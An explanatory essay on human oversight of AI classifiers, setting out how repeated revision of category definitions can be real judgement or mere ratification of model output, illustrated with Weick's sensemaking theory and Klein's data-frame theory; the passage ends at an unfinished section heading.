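# Sensemaking theory and human oversight of AI classifiers: when revising a model's categories is real judgement and when it only approves the model's output

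## What does it mean to oversee a classifier by revising its categories?

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to a category. Classifiers are used to filter spam, identify the language of a sentence, and find social media posts that break a company's rules. People oversee many of these systems. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues define human oversight as people monitoring an AI-supported task and intervening in it, usually while the system runs, to reduce risks.

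The most obvious way to oversee a classifier is to catch wrong outputs, such as a family photo labelled as pornography. Recent models have also made it practical for the overseer to change what a category means. She looks at some outputs, disputes a few, rewrites the text that tells the model what belongs in the category, and runs the model again. After several rounds, the category may reflect her own judgement, or she may only have approved what the model produced.

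### Two ways to make a classifier

In the older way of building a classifier, people write a policy, label thousands of items by hand according to it, and train a model on the results. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of two safety classification models, stresses that the training data in this method doesn't include the policy text. The classifier learns whatever patterns distinguish items with different labels, and its makers hope those patterns match the policy. If the policy changes, they have to retrain the classifier.

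*Machine Teaching* (Simard, Amershi and colleagues, 2017) describes a slow routine in a typical product group. Someone with a problem to solve wrote labelling guidelines and sent perhaps 50,000 examples to other people to label. When the labels came back, the guidelines turned out to be wrong, and the work started over. A full cycle, including engineering and testing, typically took weeks.

The newer way starts from a category definition, a written description of what belongs in a category. Moderators call a set of these definitions a policy, and researchers who label interviews or survey answers call it a codebook. A large language model, or a vision-language model that takes pictures as well as text, receives the definition and the item together and returns a label, often with an explanation. Definitions can be long. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and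 colleagues (2026) counted 3,014 words in the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,298 in that of Facebook's owner, Meta.

The method is attractive because people can now change the classifier by editing a sentence. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) acknowledges this appeal but argues that the method is too unstable to work on its own. The method also changes who does the work. Policy experts used to write the guidelines and machine-learning teams turned them into systems, often with little contact between the two. When the guidelines are part of the model's instructions, the two groups have to work much more closely, as *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) points out. The policy experts, whose judgement ought to count, can therefore revise the classifier themselves, many times in an afternoon.

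### Where the line falls, and the salad in creamy dressing

Every classifier has a decision boundary, the line between what it puts in a category and what it leaves out. For a trained classifier, Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines it as the separator the model has learned between classes. People can move the line without retraining the model. Many classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1, and a human picks the threshold above which the score counts as a yes. In Google's example, a patient scores 0.95 for a disease and counts as sick because the threshold is 0.94. A year later the patient's score is the same, but somebody has raised the threshold to 0.97, so the patient counts as healthy.

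When a category has a written definition, its boundary depends on the text and on how the model applies it, and nobody draws that boundary directly. No definition covers everything. An item is a borderline case if the current definition does not settle its category.

*Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for revising a classifier's categories, and its running example is an image classifier for "healthy food". The classifier labels a photo of lettuce and tomatoes under a thick creamy dressing as healthy food, and the user disagrees.

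If the model missed the dressing, a sharper photo or a better model would fix the mistake. But if the explanation that comes with the label correctly mentions the creamy dressing, the dispute is about whether that much cream takes a salad out of the category, and looking harder at the photo won't settle it. Someone counting calories and a parent who is glad to see a child eat any vegetable could draw the line in different places without either misreading the picture.

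The user may also have had no view about creamy salads until she saw one. Wang and colleagues give an example of a comment she might type at this point: "too much cream in this salad; a light drizzle can be in-scope". Here she distinguishes a lot of cream from a little, a distinction that isn't in the words "healthy food". She may have held it all along or made it up on the spot, and she may not be able to tell which.

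### What the overseer can do about it

Accepting or rejecting single outputs takes the least effort. But when a user removes a salad from the results, the classifier doesn't change, so it will include the next creamy salad too.

She can also correct the label and feed the correction back into training, which changes how the classifier treats other photos. But she has given an answer without a reason, so the training process has to infer whether the reason was the cream, the iceberg lettuce or the white bowl. More labels will narrow it down if she applies the same standard throughout, but people often don't. Simard and colleagues describe someone teaching a classifier to recognise web pages about gardening. The teacher labels pages about botanical gardens as gardening, then later decides that they don't belong. Those labels fitted the teacher's standard at the time, but they are now all wrong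 and somebody has to redo them. Simard and colleagues suggest splitting the category into sub-categories at the start, so that the teacher can move all the botanical garden pages out in one step.

Or she can rewrite the category. She adds a line to the definition saying that salads count unless they come in a heavy creamy dressing, though a light drizzle is fine. That line can change the label on every salad the classifier processes, including those she never looks at. This is the most powerful way for her to intervene, but also the hardest. She has to put what bothers her into words and foresee what else those words might cover, such as yoghurt with berries, which is also fairly creamy. She also can't assume the model will apply the line as she meant it. According to *Case as Judge* (2026), small changes in a policy's wording can alter decisions on the same content.

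Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, asked 37 non-programmers to build personal filters for YouTube comments by labelling examples, writing rules, and instructing a language model in plain words, with up to fifteen minutes for each method. Instructing the model generally produced better filters, and did so faster, though these filters often stopped improving within the first five minutes. Participants found labelling easiest when their preferences were intuitive and ill-defined, and instructing easiest when they had a fairly clear and general idea of what they wanted. So people who are least sure what their category should include may find it hardest to describe in writing, and may prefer to label examples.

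### Precision, recall and the F1 score

Researchers test whether this works by comparing the classifier's labels with a set of reference labels. Precision is the share of items assigned to a category that belong there. Recall is the share of items belonging to the category that the classifier found. Improving one tends to worsen the other. Google explains in its teaching material that a stricter threshold usually means fewer false alarms but more misses.

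Suppose the user goes through 200 photos and decides that 40 of them show healthy food. The classifier picks out 50 photos, and 30 of those are among her 40. Precision is 30/50, or 0.60, and recall is 30/40, or 0.75. The F1 score combines the two into their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower value when the two are far apart:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

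Accuracy alone would make this classifier look better than it is. It labelled 170 of the 200 photos correctly, or 85 per cent, but a classifier that rejected every photo would reach 80 per cent and find nothing.

On a random sample of Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues found that the platform's own moderation system had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12. Everything it flagged was flagged correctly, but it missed most of what it should have caught. Its F1 score was 0.22, far below the 0.56 that an ordinary average of precision and recall would give. The best model they tested reached an F1 score of 0.60 when given Bluesky's written policy and 0.59 when shown earlier moderation decisions instead, so written definitions and examples worked about equally well, though the examples took roughly three times as much money and time. That comparison covers only examples placed in a model's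 instructions. OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than its own policy-reading models.

All of these scores depend on whose labels serve as the reference. For the Bluesky posts, two of the researchers labelled everything and a third settled their disagreements. The "healthy food" classifier is meant to capture one person's category, so the sensible reference is that person's own labels rather than a panel's. F1 then measures agreement between the classifier and its user, but not whether the classifier or the user changed to produce that agreement.

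### Two readings of repeated revision

The organisational theorist Karl Weick uses "sensemaking" to mean working out what is going on in an unclear situation well enough to act in it. *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing* (Weick, 2020) describes it as a loop from a flux of experience to hunches, then to words, then to actions, and back to the flux.

Repeatedly revising a category closely resembles that loop. A user feels vaguely uneasy about a photo of a salad, puts the unease into words, edits the definition, and starts again with a new batch of photos. On the hopeful reading, people use this process to work out their own judgement and impose it on the classifier. Wang and colleagues take this view in *Agile Deliberation*, where users often start with only a vague idea of their category and make it precise by considering borderline cases. On this view, a user who began with a two-word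 description ends with a definition she can defend, which the classifier then applies.

The same vagueness also supports an unflattering reading, that the user is only approving the model's suggestions. If she has no settled view about creamy salads, several answers will look acceptable to her, and the model supplies one before she has found her own. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) raise this worry in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* about people who check a language model's labels in subjective tasks. People lean towards the first plausible option they see (anchoring bias), so they may "review and confirm" plausible labels and so shift the decision boundary. A system that also explains its labels and drafts the revised definition gives the user more to confirm in each round. On this reading, she approves a reasonable sentence about dressings that excludes creamy salads, but she would also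 have approved one that included them.

Real judgement and mere approval of the model's output can both produce a string of comments, a longer definition and a higher F1 score. The score rises when the user's labels and the classifier's become more alike, regardless of which has changed.

Ratification is approval that a person would have given to any plausible output from the model. Agreement alone doesn't show ratification, because the person might have rejected a different output. A user who accepts the model's label for a fruit bowl, but would have objected to the opposite label, has not ratified it. Nor has a user who changes her mind because the model's explanation raised a consideration that she weighed and found good, since persuasion is a normal way to reach a judgement.

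Judgement is meaningful when it rests on the person's own reasons, can detect errors, and can change the outcome. These requirements overlap with Langer and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, which include access to the relevant facts, the power to affect the system, self-control and fitting intentions. The law sets its own standards, including Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act. A person can meet some of the requirements for meaningful judgement and fail others. A user with a veto but no view of her own can change the outcome but has no reasons for doing so. Another user may write excellent reasons into a category's definition without changing how the model labels anything.

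In one sitting, the same person can also exercise real judgement at one level and only approve the model's output at another. She may reject a hundred salads, each for a good reason of her own, and still have only approved the list of sub-categories that the model proposed in the first minute.

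## How do people make sense of events, according to Weick?

Karl Weick thought that people who study organisations pay too much attention to decisions. Someone making a decision already knows, more or less, what the choice is about. Weick was interested in the earlier stage, when people can't yet say what they are facing. *Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 2005) describes sensemaking as the continuing development, in hindsight, of plausible images that rationalise what people are doing. The definition doesn't require these images to be true, which matters for someone reviewing a classifier.

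### The fire at Mann Gulch

Weick's best-known case is a wildfire. On 5 August 1949, fifteen smokejumpers (firefighters who parachute into remote country) landed in Mann Gulch, Montana, where a ranger had been fighting a small fire alone for four hours. Spotters on the plane thought the crew would have it under control by ten the next morning. The crew called such a fire a "10:00 fire". In *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, Weick (1993) argues that they kept this label for far too long.

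The flames looked intense, but the smokejumpers concluded that the fire couldn't be serious because their foreman, Wagner Dodge, had stopped to eat with the ranger and one of them was taking photographs. Then Dodge saw that the fire had crossed the gulch and was 200 yards ahead, between them and the river. He turned the men uphill, with thirty-foot flames gaining on them, and shouted at them to drop their tools. Then he lit a fire in the grass in front of them and told them to lie down in the patch it had burned, but nobody did. Dodge survived in the ashes, two others escaped through a crevice in the ridge, and thirteen men died.

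In Weick's reading, the men lost their sense of what was happening and their means of rebuilding it at the same time. A firefighter without tools is no longer sure what he is. The second in command normally walked at the back and checked that everyone had understood the orders, but he had been leading from the front. Noise and smoke kept the men from comparing impressions. By the time Dodge lit the escape fire, which would have saved them, it seemed insane to them.

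Earlier that afternoon, the crew had a label for the fire before they had seen much of it, and they interpreted what they saw to fit that label. A reviewer who sees a classifier's output beside a photo of a salad is not in the same danger, but she also has a label before she has examined the photo.

### The properties of sensemaking

Weick, in *Sensemaking in Organizations* (1995), lists seven properties of sensemaking: it is grounded in identity, retrospective, enactive, social, ongoing, focused on extracted cues, and driven by plausibility rather than accuracy. These properties largely expand on a question he liked to ask, "How can I know what I think until I see what I say?" *Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) applies all seven to people who use machine-learning systems. Weick's book is about organisations, so any prediction drawn from it about the reviewer of a "healthy food"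 classifier is an extrapolation.

Sensemaking is retrospective because people understand what they have done by looking back at it, and their present concerns determine which parts of the past they look at. They usually have too many possible meanings rather than too little information, so Weick thinks they need clearer priorities more than extra detail. A reviewer who has accepted a dozen salads and rejected three will find out what her standard is by looking over those fifteen labels. If she is counting calories that week, she will probably find a rule about calories, and in hindsight the rule will seem to have guided her from the start.

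People favour explanations that let them keep a good and consistent opinion of themselves. Weick calls this identity. Kaur and colleagues imagine a doctor who posts frankly about vaccines, including their rare side effects, and finds that a platform has removed some of the posts for several reasons. The doctor settles on the one about graphic pictures, because it doesn't challenge the doctor's sense of duty, and looks no further. Similarly, a reviewer who wrote the category definition herself will probably blame the model for a bad label before she blames her own wording.

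People also shape their conclusions for whoever they expect to check them, even when that person is absent. The reviewer may accept a creamy salad if only she will use the filter, but exclude it if she expects a dietitian to read her comments.

Sensemaking is also ongoing, in that people are always in the middle of something else. Interruptions stir up emotion, and people then tend to recall past events that felt similar rather than ones that looked similar. If an angry complaint about a wrongly blocked photo interrupts the reviewer, she will probably remember other wrongful blocks and judge the next batch more leniently.

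Extracted cues are small, familiar details from which people build a picture of the whole. If the model's explanation mentions the dressing, the reviewer is likely to think the question is about dressing and miss the fried chicken under the lettuce. The psychologist Gary Klein's data-frame theory, which Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld cite, describes more closely how a few such details bring to mind a frame, a story or plan that explains the rest.

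### Enactment, or how the reviewer makes some of her own evidence

Weick (1988), in *Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations*, describes enactment as a two-step process. First, people single out part of what is in front of them, guided by their expectations. Then they act on that part, still guided by their expectations, and often make it more like what they expected.

Weick gives the example of a gauge that shows an unexpected rise in temperature. Someone might tap it, call a supervisor, or carry on with a tea break. Each response leads to a different situation, and people then respond to the situation they have partly created. Weick accepts that the tank and the pipes are real, but he argues that people construct what such things mean and, by acting on them, change what happens next.

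Suppose the reviewer expects creamy dressings to be the main problem with her classifier. She searches for creamy salads, finds plenty, adds a line excluding them, and runs the classifier again. The accepted pile now has hardly any creamy salads, and she takes this as a sign that the revision worked. But the pile would look just as clean if her new line had also excluded every bowl of yoghurt, because those photos would be in the rejected pile, where she isn't looking.

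In his 2020 essay, Weick takes a much grimmer example from an article by D. Wilkinson on intensive care. Doctors predict that an extremely premature baby will die, so they withdraw life support. The baby dies, the prediction looks accurate, and nobody finds out whether the baby could have lived with full treatment. Moderators who remove every post that a classifier flags have a milder version of this problem, since they never see how readers would have taken the posts.

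Commitment makes it harder to escape the loop. Weick argues that when people choose a public action they can't undo, they look harder for reasons to justify it, and those reasons become assumptions that nobody questions. His main case is the 1984 gas disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India. The plant had kept its dangerous process secret, partly to avoid alarming people. During the leak, staff turned the warning siren off after five minutes and didn't restart it until gas had been escaping for ninety minutes. Similarly, a reviewer who has announced a new policy to her colleagues has more to defend than one who is trying out a sentence in a draft.

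Weick thought that this loop seldom closes completely, because people's preconceptions are usually weak, their actions new and their memories flawed. These protections may be weaker for a classifier with a written definition. Once the reviewer's hunch about cream is in the instructions, it stays there until somebody edits it, and the model applies it to every new photo. She can still find out what her revision did, but she has to make a point of checking, by looking through the rejected pile or trying each version on photos she picked before she started.

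### Plausibility, and why a sense of understanding is not proof

Weick regards accuracy as nice to have but not necessary for sensemaking. People face more information than they can take in, so they filter it. Filtering makes them worse at deliberating but better at acting, and he thinks acting matters more when things keep changing. People also can't tell at the time whether what they perceive is accurate, and they find out only afterwards, if at all. In the meantime, they need a good story, one that is coherent, fits their experience and sounds reasonable to other people.

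The belief that this was a 10:00 fire made a good story because it fitted the crew's experience, the foreman's supper and the photographs. But it was false, and the men's feeling that they understood the fire was not evidence that they did.

Kaur and colleagues describe how the same thing could happen with a classifier. In their hypothetical example, a radiologist uses a model to check chest X-rays for Covid-19, along with a saliency map, which highlights the areas that most influenced the model's prediction. Some of the highlighted areas are in the lungs, which is reassuring, but others are near the edges of the picture and reflect how the X-ray was taken. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reported in 2021 that real models of this kind sometimes rely on the markers that label the left or right side of the body. A radiologist who notices the odd areas might still explain them away, perhaps by supposing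 that the patient was coughing and couldn't keep still, and then stop looking because that explanation accounts for everything on the screen.

A plausible story about why the model excluded the salad photo can be wrong in the same way. An explanation could mention dressing when the label really depended on the white bowl. The reviewer decides where to draw the line on cream, so on that point, having a story she can defend is close to having a reason. But the opposite story may be just as plausible, so she could still be only ratifying the model's output.

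Weick's remedy is to believe and doubt at the same time. His 2020 essay gives the example of wildland firefighters, who post lookouts and keep in touch with each other to act on what they know about the fire. They also mark out at least two escape routes and a safe area in case they are wrong. In an interview with Butcher in *Karl Weick Embracing Curiosity in the Face of Uncertainty*, the management scholar Sally Maitlis says that people need plausible accounts to keep acting, but that the first one reduces their anxiety and so may end the inquiry too soon. A reviewer might apply doubt by keeping the old definition and a sample of rejected photos while the new definition is in use.

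### From organisations to machine learning

Kaur and colleagues turn each property into a claim about the explanations that people receive with a model's output.

| Property | Claim about explanations |
|---|---|
| Identity | Given several explanations, people take in the ones that support a good view of themselves |
| Social contact | An explanation's effectiveness varies with the social setting |
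| Retrospect | Explaining before people have reflected on the model and its predictions harms sensemaking |
| Enactment | The order in which people see explanations affects how they understand the model |
| Ongoing events | The emotion that an interruption causes changes what people understand |
| Extracted cues | Highlighting different parts of an explanation can lead to different understandings |
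| Plausibility | Given several plausible explanations, people aren't inclined to search for the accurate one |

The claims about social setting, order, interruption and highlighting predict only that these factors have some effect, so almost any effect would fit them. An experiment could disprove the claims about identity, retrospect and plausibility, because they predict the direction of an effect.

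The claim about retrospect matters most in practice, because many systems return a label and a reason together. Kaur and colleagues argue that a radiologist who gets the explanation immediately has no need to work out what the explanation might be. Putting together a story that agrees with the model is then easier than studying the X-ray.

They propose these claims without testing them, though some of the experiments they cite are relevant. They report, for instance, that Bansal and colleagues (2021) found explanations made people more likely to accept a model's output whether or not it was correct. This fits the claim about plausibility, but it concerns whether people get an explanation, not when they get it. Trials in which people record their own judgement before they see the model's answer come closer to testing the claim about timing. But these trials delay both the answer and the explanation,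 so a benefit could come from delaying either one.

Other researchers have extended the theory without testing it. Gagnon, DeRegt and Lapointe (2025), in *Clarity in Complexity*, drew on 114 papers to argue that a model isn't explainable in itself, and that users and systems arrive at explanations together over repeated exchanges. If so, a reviewer's questions and disputes help produce the explanation she ends up with, which is another example of enactment.

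### What critics say about Weick

Many more researchers have used the theory than criticized it. In *Making sense of the sensemaking perspective* (2014), Sandberg and Tsoukas identified only a handful who had engaged with it critically, so its popularity is weak evidence that it is right.

The blog post *Error and Blame, part 1* (2015) questions whether Weick's analysis of Mann Gulch is empirically correct, given how much research and management advice draws on it. People sometimes reply that Weick isn't making empirical claims and only wants to get his readers to think. That would be a fair defence of a provocative essay, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to base working practices on his analysis.

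Weick defended his evidence, which came from Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire*, and praised Maclean for combining interviews, documents, physical traces and mathematical models of how fires spread. These sources are much better evidence of where the fire went and when than of what the thirteen men who died were thinking, so Mann Gulch illustrates the theory well but can't test it. Maclean took the two living survivors back to the gulch in 1978, almost thirty years after the fire, and found that they remembered the minutes before they reached safety less accurately than what came after.

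In *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill*, Parrish, Clark and Holloway (2020) observe that scholars since Mann Gulch have repeatedly studied what comes after enactment. Their paper returns to enactment itself, using a 2013 fire in Arizona that killed 19 firefighters.

Another complaint is that Weick leaves out power. Schildt, Mantere and Cornelissen (2020) write that researchers still understand little about how power affects sensemaking, and they list Weick's 2005 article with Sutcliffe and Obstfeld among the reviews that had noticed the gap. Weick later conceded that his analysis of Mann Gulch had paid too little attention to disagreement over meaning. When Dodge called his second in command towards the escape fire, the man shouted back "to hell with that". He may have understood the order and rejected it. The omission of power matters for classifiers because a contract worker who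 labels photos and a manager who owns the policy can see the same salad differently, and only the manager can change the definition.

Weick also admitted that the body was missing from his theory. A reviewer's unease about a photo may well start as a feeling she can't yet put into words, and the theory explains less about that stage than about what she does once she has the words.

### Does AI stop people questioning their premises?

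Two scholars recently disagreed about whether AI makes these problems worse. Dariusz Jemielniak holds that it suppresses reflexive judgement, the capacity to question one's own premises, revise one's aims and notice when established categories no longer fit. Przegalinska replies in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique* that he compares AI with an idealised picture of human organisations. She cites Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who found in the 1970s that organisations tend to correct errors without questioning their existing norms. She also cites Weick's 1995 book for its account of how shared interpretations filter out anomalies, and Diane Vaughan's study of how NASA came to treat warning signs as routine before the Challenger disaster.

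Przegalinska accepts that poorly designed AI systems suppress this kind of judgement. But she argues that algorithms can also encourage it by making patterns in decisions visible, so that people can examine and challenge them. She thinks the useful comparison is between people working with algorithms and people working without them, and she considers the evidence on that mixed.

Mann Gulch supports her historical point, since the crew clung to the wrong category with no computer involved. But AI could still change the problem. Comes (2026) argues in *Sensemaking AI* that AI systems which filter and rank information already take part in sensemaking, because they influence what people notice and ignore. A reviewer who sees only the photos that a classifier has selected, each with a fluent reason attached, may have fewer chances to be surprised than one who goes through the whole pile. However,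 she also has a written definition that she can read and dispute, which the men at Mann Gulch didn't have for the 10:00 fire.

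## How does Klein's data-frame theory describe human reasoning?

Weick tells us a lot about the crew at Mann Gulch but little about how one man goes on believing a fire is small. Gary Klein studies this kind of individual reasoning. He and his colleagues spent decades studying how firefighters, nurses and military officers size up a situation under pressure, and his company developed the data-frame theory under a US Army contract that ran from 2001 to 2004. *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2* (Klein, Moon and Hoffman, 2006) presented the theory to designers of intelligent systems, and a 2007 chapter by Klein, Phillips, Rall and Peluso describes it at greater length. The Army project's final report is *FOCUS* (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007).

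### A few clues call up a frame

In Klein's theory, people make sense of events by fitting data into a frame while also fitting a frame around the data. A frame is a structure that explains things by relating them to each other. Andy Matuschak's notes on the 2007 chapter, *Klein et al*, give its examples as a story, a map, a script or a plan.

One or two striking facts bring a frame to mind before people have collected all the facts. People use at most three or four of these facts, which Klein calls anchors. These anchors are not the same as anchoring bias.

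Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake*, an essay for business readers, reprints a case from the chapter. Two Army helicopters collided during a night exercise, and a staff officer, Captain B., tried to work out why. At first he knew only that it was dark, so he supposed that a pilot wearing night-vision goggles had drifted. When he heard about bad weather, he blamed the clouds. He then learned that the aircraft had been flying below the clouds and that the rear one was carrying a load on a sling, which would have made it hard to slow down. This didn't explain why the least agile helicopter was at the back. The wind had shifted, so the group had switched to an approach with a U-turn that nobody had rehearsed, and the loaded helicopter had moved to the rear so that it could still drop its load in the right place.

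Captain B. built a different story from each new anchor, and each story led him to ask about something new. The loaded helicopter's position seemed odd only to someone who already suspected the sling.

Klein and his co-authors make a similar point when they claim that frames define what counts as data. In another of their cases, a young Marine sergeant watching a desert saw an enemy tank take cover and reported one tank. A brigadier general saw the same tank, but he knew that tanks seldom operate alone. He searched the places where a second would be, found it, and kept looking until he had found a whole camouflaged company and its supply post. His knowledge of how tanks operate gave him a reason to check desert that looked empty, and the sergeant had no such reason.

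### Six things people do with a frame

Klein's group names six activities: elaborating a frame, questioning it, preserving it, comparing it with another, seeking a new one, and reframing. People may do only one or two of them, and in no fixed order. *Instructional Methods for Training Sensemaking Skills*, by Klein's colleagues Phillips and Battaglia (2003), illustrates most of the six with the example of Joe, a trainee pilot who got lost over Ohio.

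Joe was flying a small Cessna alone to an airport about 45 minutes south. His frame was his planned route. At first he elaborated this frame, meaning he filled it in with new data. As he flew over each town, he matched it to the next one on his map and updated his position.

The first town looked a little too large, but Joe assumed it had grown since the map was made. The first runway pointed 20 or 30 degrees away from the direction on the map, and that didn't bother him either. Joe was preserving his frame, which means discounting contrary data or explaining them away.

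After half an hour Joe passed a runway that was more than 45 degrees off, and he began to question the frame. Questioning a frame means noticing that the data don't fit it, which a person can do without having a better explanation. Joe's instruments showed him on course, so he kept going, but he paid more attention to the ground and saw trees. He reasoned that flat land in Ohio is farmland, so wooded land was probably hilly, and his map showed higher ground to the east.

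Then he reached the Ohio River. Its bends and the riverside factory chimneys didn't match where he was supposed to be, and he couldn't explain them away. He had to seek a frame, using the river to find fresh anchors. After matching the bends to his map, he could reframe his position as 30 to 40 miles east of his route. He planned a new course and landed safely, and mechanics found that his directional gyroscope was off by about 20 degrees.

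Reframing changed the meaning of what Joe had already seen. The first town, which had seemed to have grown, was a different town further east. Sieck and colleagues describe recovering discarded data in this way as part of reframing.

Joe never compared frames, so Phillips and Battaglia turn to nurses who care for premature babies. These nurses often gather evidence for two rival accounts at once, that a baby is doing well and that the baby has an infection. In a case from the 2007 chapter, a nurse noticed at 2:30 that a usually alert baby lay limp in her mother's arms, though the monitors showed nothing wrong. Around four o'clock the baby's colour was changing and she had undigested food in her stomach, which the nurse thought might be because her mother had been holding her. By five the baby was grey and her breathing kept stopping. The staff knew she was in trouble before laboratory tests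 confirmed an infection. According to Commoncog, experts can consider two or three frames at once like this, but they do worse if they try more.

### When people stop, and when they should have

Sensemaking stops when the data and the frame agree. According to Matuschak's notes, this means the frame explains every important fact and no important part of it is unclear. Captain B. stopped once his story explained why the loaded helicopter was at the back. People usually feel satisfied at this point and move on to deciding what to do. They resume sensemaking only if something turns up that the frame can't explain.

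The rule depends on how well a frame fits the data, and a wrong frame can fit well enough for a long time. Joe was 30 minutes into a 45-minute flight before he felt uneasy. Like Weick's plausible stories, a frame that explains all the data feels the same whether it is true or false.

Klein's group uses the term "fixation" for holding on to a bad frame by repeatedly explaining away contrary evidence. Phillips and Battaglia cite a 1984 experiment in which Feltovich and colleagues gave doctors cases where a test result pointed to a textbook diagnosis, but the patient's history pointed to a different, correct one. The more experienced doctors took the history into account, while the less experienced ones settled on the textbook diagnosis.

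People fixate partly because a fact that anchors one frame is hard to use in another. Joe's instruments anchored his belief that he was on course, so as long as he trusted them, he had to think something was wrong with the map. Expert doctors get around this by remembering diseases in groups that share symptoms. A symptom then brings several candidates to mind, and the doctors rule them out one by one. Commoncog points out that this works because the human body changes so little, and that it would be much less useful in business, where new possibilities keep appearing.

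Preserving a frame isn't always a mistake, though. Joe's excuses look foolish only because we know about the gyroscope. Maps do go out of date, and a pilot who changed course whenever a town looked too big would get lost much more often than Joe did. Sieck and colleagues mention research by Kevin Dunbar, who watched biologists in their laboratories. The more experienced ones were more willing to give up a hypothesis when results contradicted it, but the very experienced ones sometimes threw out good data that supported their hypotheses.

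The theory gives no rule by which Joe could have told whether he was being sensible or fixated. A reasonable warning sign is a growing number of separate excuses. An old map could explain the size of a town, but it would hardly explain why a runway pointed the wrong way, and the second runway was a worse mismatch than the first. A single compass fault would have explained all of these discrepancies.

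The same reasoning leads Klein's group to an unusual view of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. They argue that a person who searches with a frame in mind will naturally find data that fit it, and that there is no need to call this a bias. The nurse who suspected an infection was right to look for more signs of infection. But the ordinary use of a frame can also lead to wrong conclusions. The chapter cites a study by Patterson and colleagues (1998) in which intelligence analysts who began with misleading articles often carried the distortion through their later searches and reached wrong conclusions.

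### What experts and novices share

Klein's team expected experts to reason in more complex ways than novices. To test this, they studied six experienced and six inexperienced Army officers who worked in information operations, which involves influencing what people in a conflict zone think and do. The officers read a series of 11 to 17 short reports from a peacekeeping mission in Bosnia and commented after each one. In one scenario, a sewage problem in a refugee camp gradually turned into a cholera outbreak.

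The two groups drew the same kinds of inference. Both looked for causes and effects and tried to connect everything, including messages the researchers had added as noise. But the experts found more connections, questioned the quality of the reports more often, and were less likely to dismiss an important message.

Phillips and Battaglia conclude that experts know more but don't have a better method. Their knowledge comes in pieces, such as the general's rule about tanks or Joe's rule about trees, which they put together when needed. With more pieces, they can build better frames and form more exact expectations, so they notice sooner when something is wrong. Experts also act to get information. For example, a naval commander who couldn't tell whether an approaching aircraft was hostile locked his weapon sights on it, and the pilot turned away.

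A small training study supports the idea that this skill depends on particular knowledge. Ten Marine lieutenants, each mentored by an expert, practised commanding a platoon in simulated ambushes. Each scenario contained a different danger, such as an attack from the side. Practising one danger didn't help the lieutenants anticipate the next, even on identical terrain. When tested on a danger they had practised, set on slightly different ground, they did significantly better than on new dangers. With only ten trainees, the study can't rule out a modest general benefit.

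### Sixty people, a governor and a bus

In the last year of the Army project, Sieck and colleagues tested the theory more formally. They began by recoding comments from 11 of the information officers, five of them experts. They couldn't separate all six sensemaking activities in the comments, so they used three categories. Elaborating made up 64 per cent of the experts' sensemaking comments, questioning 32 per cent and comparing 5 per cent, compared with 61, 37 and 2 per cent for novices. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with 11 people only a very large one would have been. The experiment is therefore consistent with the claim that experts and novices make sense of situations in the same way, but gives it little support.

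The next two experiments involved 60 people: 20 members of the public, 23 officers who had nearly finished their training in information operations, and 17 officers with field experience. They all read about a provincial governor in Afghanistan who supported the government and had no history of working with America's enemies. But people had recently seen him meeting with those enemies, and he had left town for two or three weeks. The participants described what they thought was going on.

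| | Public | Trained novices | Field experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial confidence, out of 100 | 53.2 | 68.5 | 70.6 |
| Average number of explanations considered | 1.15 | 0.78 | 1.41 |
| Questioned the evidence against the governor | 45% | 65% | 77% |
| Said they should suspend judgement | 30% | 57% | 59% |
| Took Afghan culture into account | 5% | 22% | 53% |

The experienced officers questioned more and knew better what to ask about. But they were also among the most confident, and Sieck and colleagues call the evidence on whether experts fixate less "quite mixed". In the real incident, the governor was trying to build bridges between rival groups. Only 12 per cent of the experienced officers, 5 per cent of the public and none of the novices thought of anything like this. The novices were also the least likely to consider that the governor might be on America's side, though this result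 was only just significant. Perhaps a little training had given them one suspicious frame and not much else.

The other scenario came from Kosovo, where American forces had been escorting a bus that took Serb students to college. When they withdrew the armoured vehicles, the number of passengers fell from 60–80 a day to 10. The students' mothers were keeping them at home, so the right question was whether somebody else was making the decision. Five of the 17 experienced officers asked this, compared with three of the other 43 participants, and the numbers were the same for asking why the students had stopped riding. Experience made people more likely to ask a good question, but most of the experienced officers still didn't. Only three of the 60 participants thought of the families, and experience made no difference to that.

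### What makes people question a frame?

Later researchers have tried to get people to doubt their first explanation. In *Easy Does It*, Lehman and Veinott (2022) asked people to explain ambiguous social situations. People who came up with explanations more easily also tended to be more ready to question their frame. This is only a correlation, but it would help explain why experts, who have more material for building alternatives, recover sooner.

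The two researchers then ran an experiment with 125 students. In one of the four stories, you eat at a new restaurant with colleagues and are ill the next day. The students divided 100 points among three explanations: food poisoning, a colleague's illness, or a flare-up of a chronic condition. Half of them then read a "what if" question that asked them to imagine they hadn't gone to the restaurant but had still fallen ill. The other half read a neutral question about a presentation at work. Everyone divided the points again.

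Across the four stories, the favoured explanation lost about 25 points among students who read a "what if" question and about 5 among the rest. Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Questioning in sensemaking*, describe this as a simple and effective strategy. The effect is large, but the question about the restaurant nearly states the alternative, and the stories have no right answers, so the students may have changed their minds without judging any better. The researchers had earlier found that having people think up their own "what if" questions didn't help. If people need somebody else to raise doubts, whoever raises them can also steer people's judgement, which matters when a reviewer's questions come from the system she is reviewing. Lehman (2024), in *The Question of Questioning*, later tested three such strategies and tried one in academic hiring.

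### Klein beside Weick, and beside Pirolli and Card

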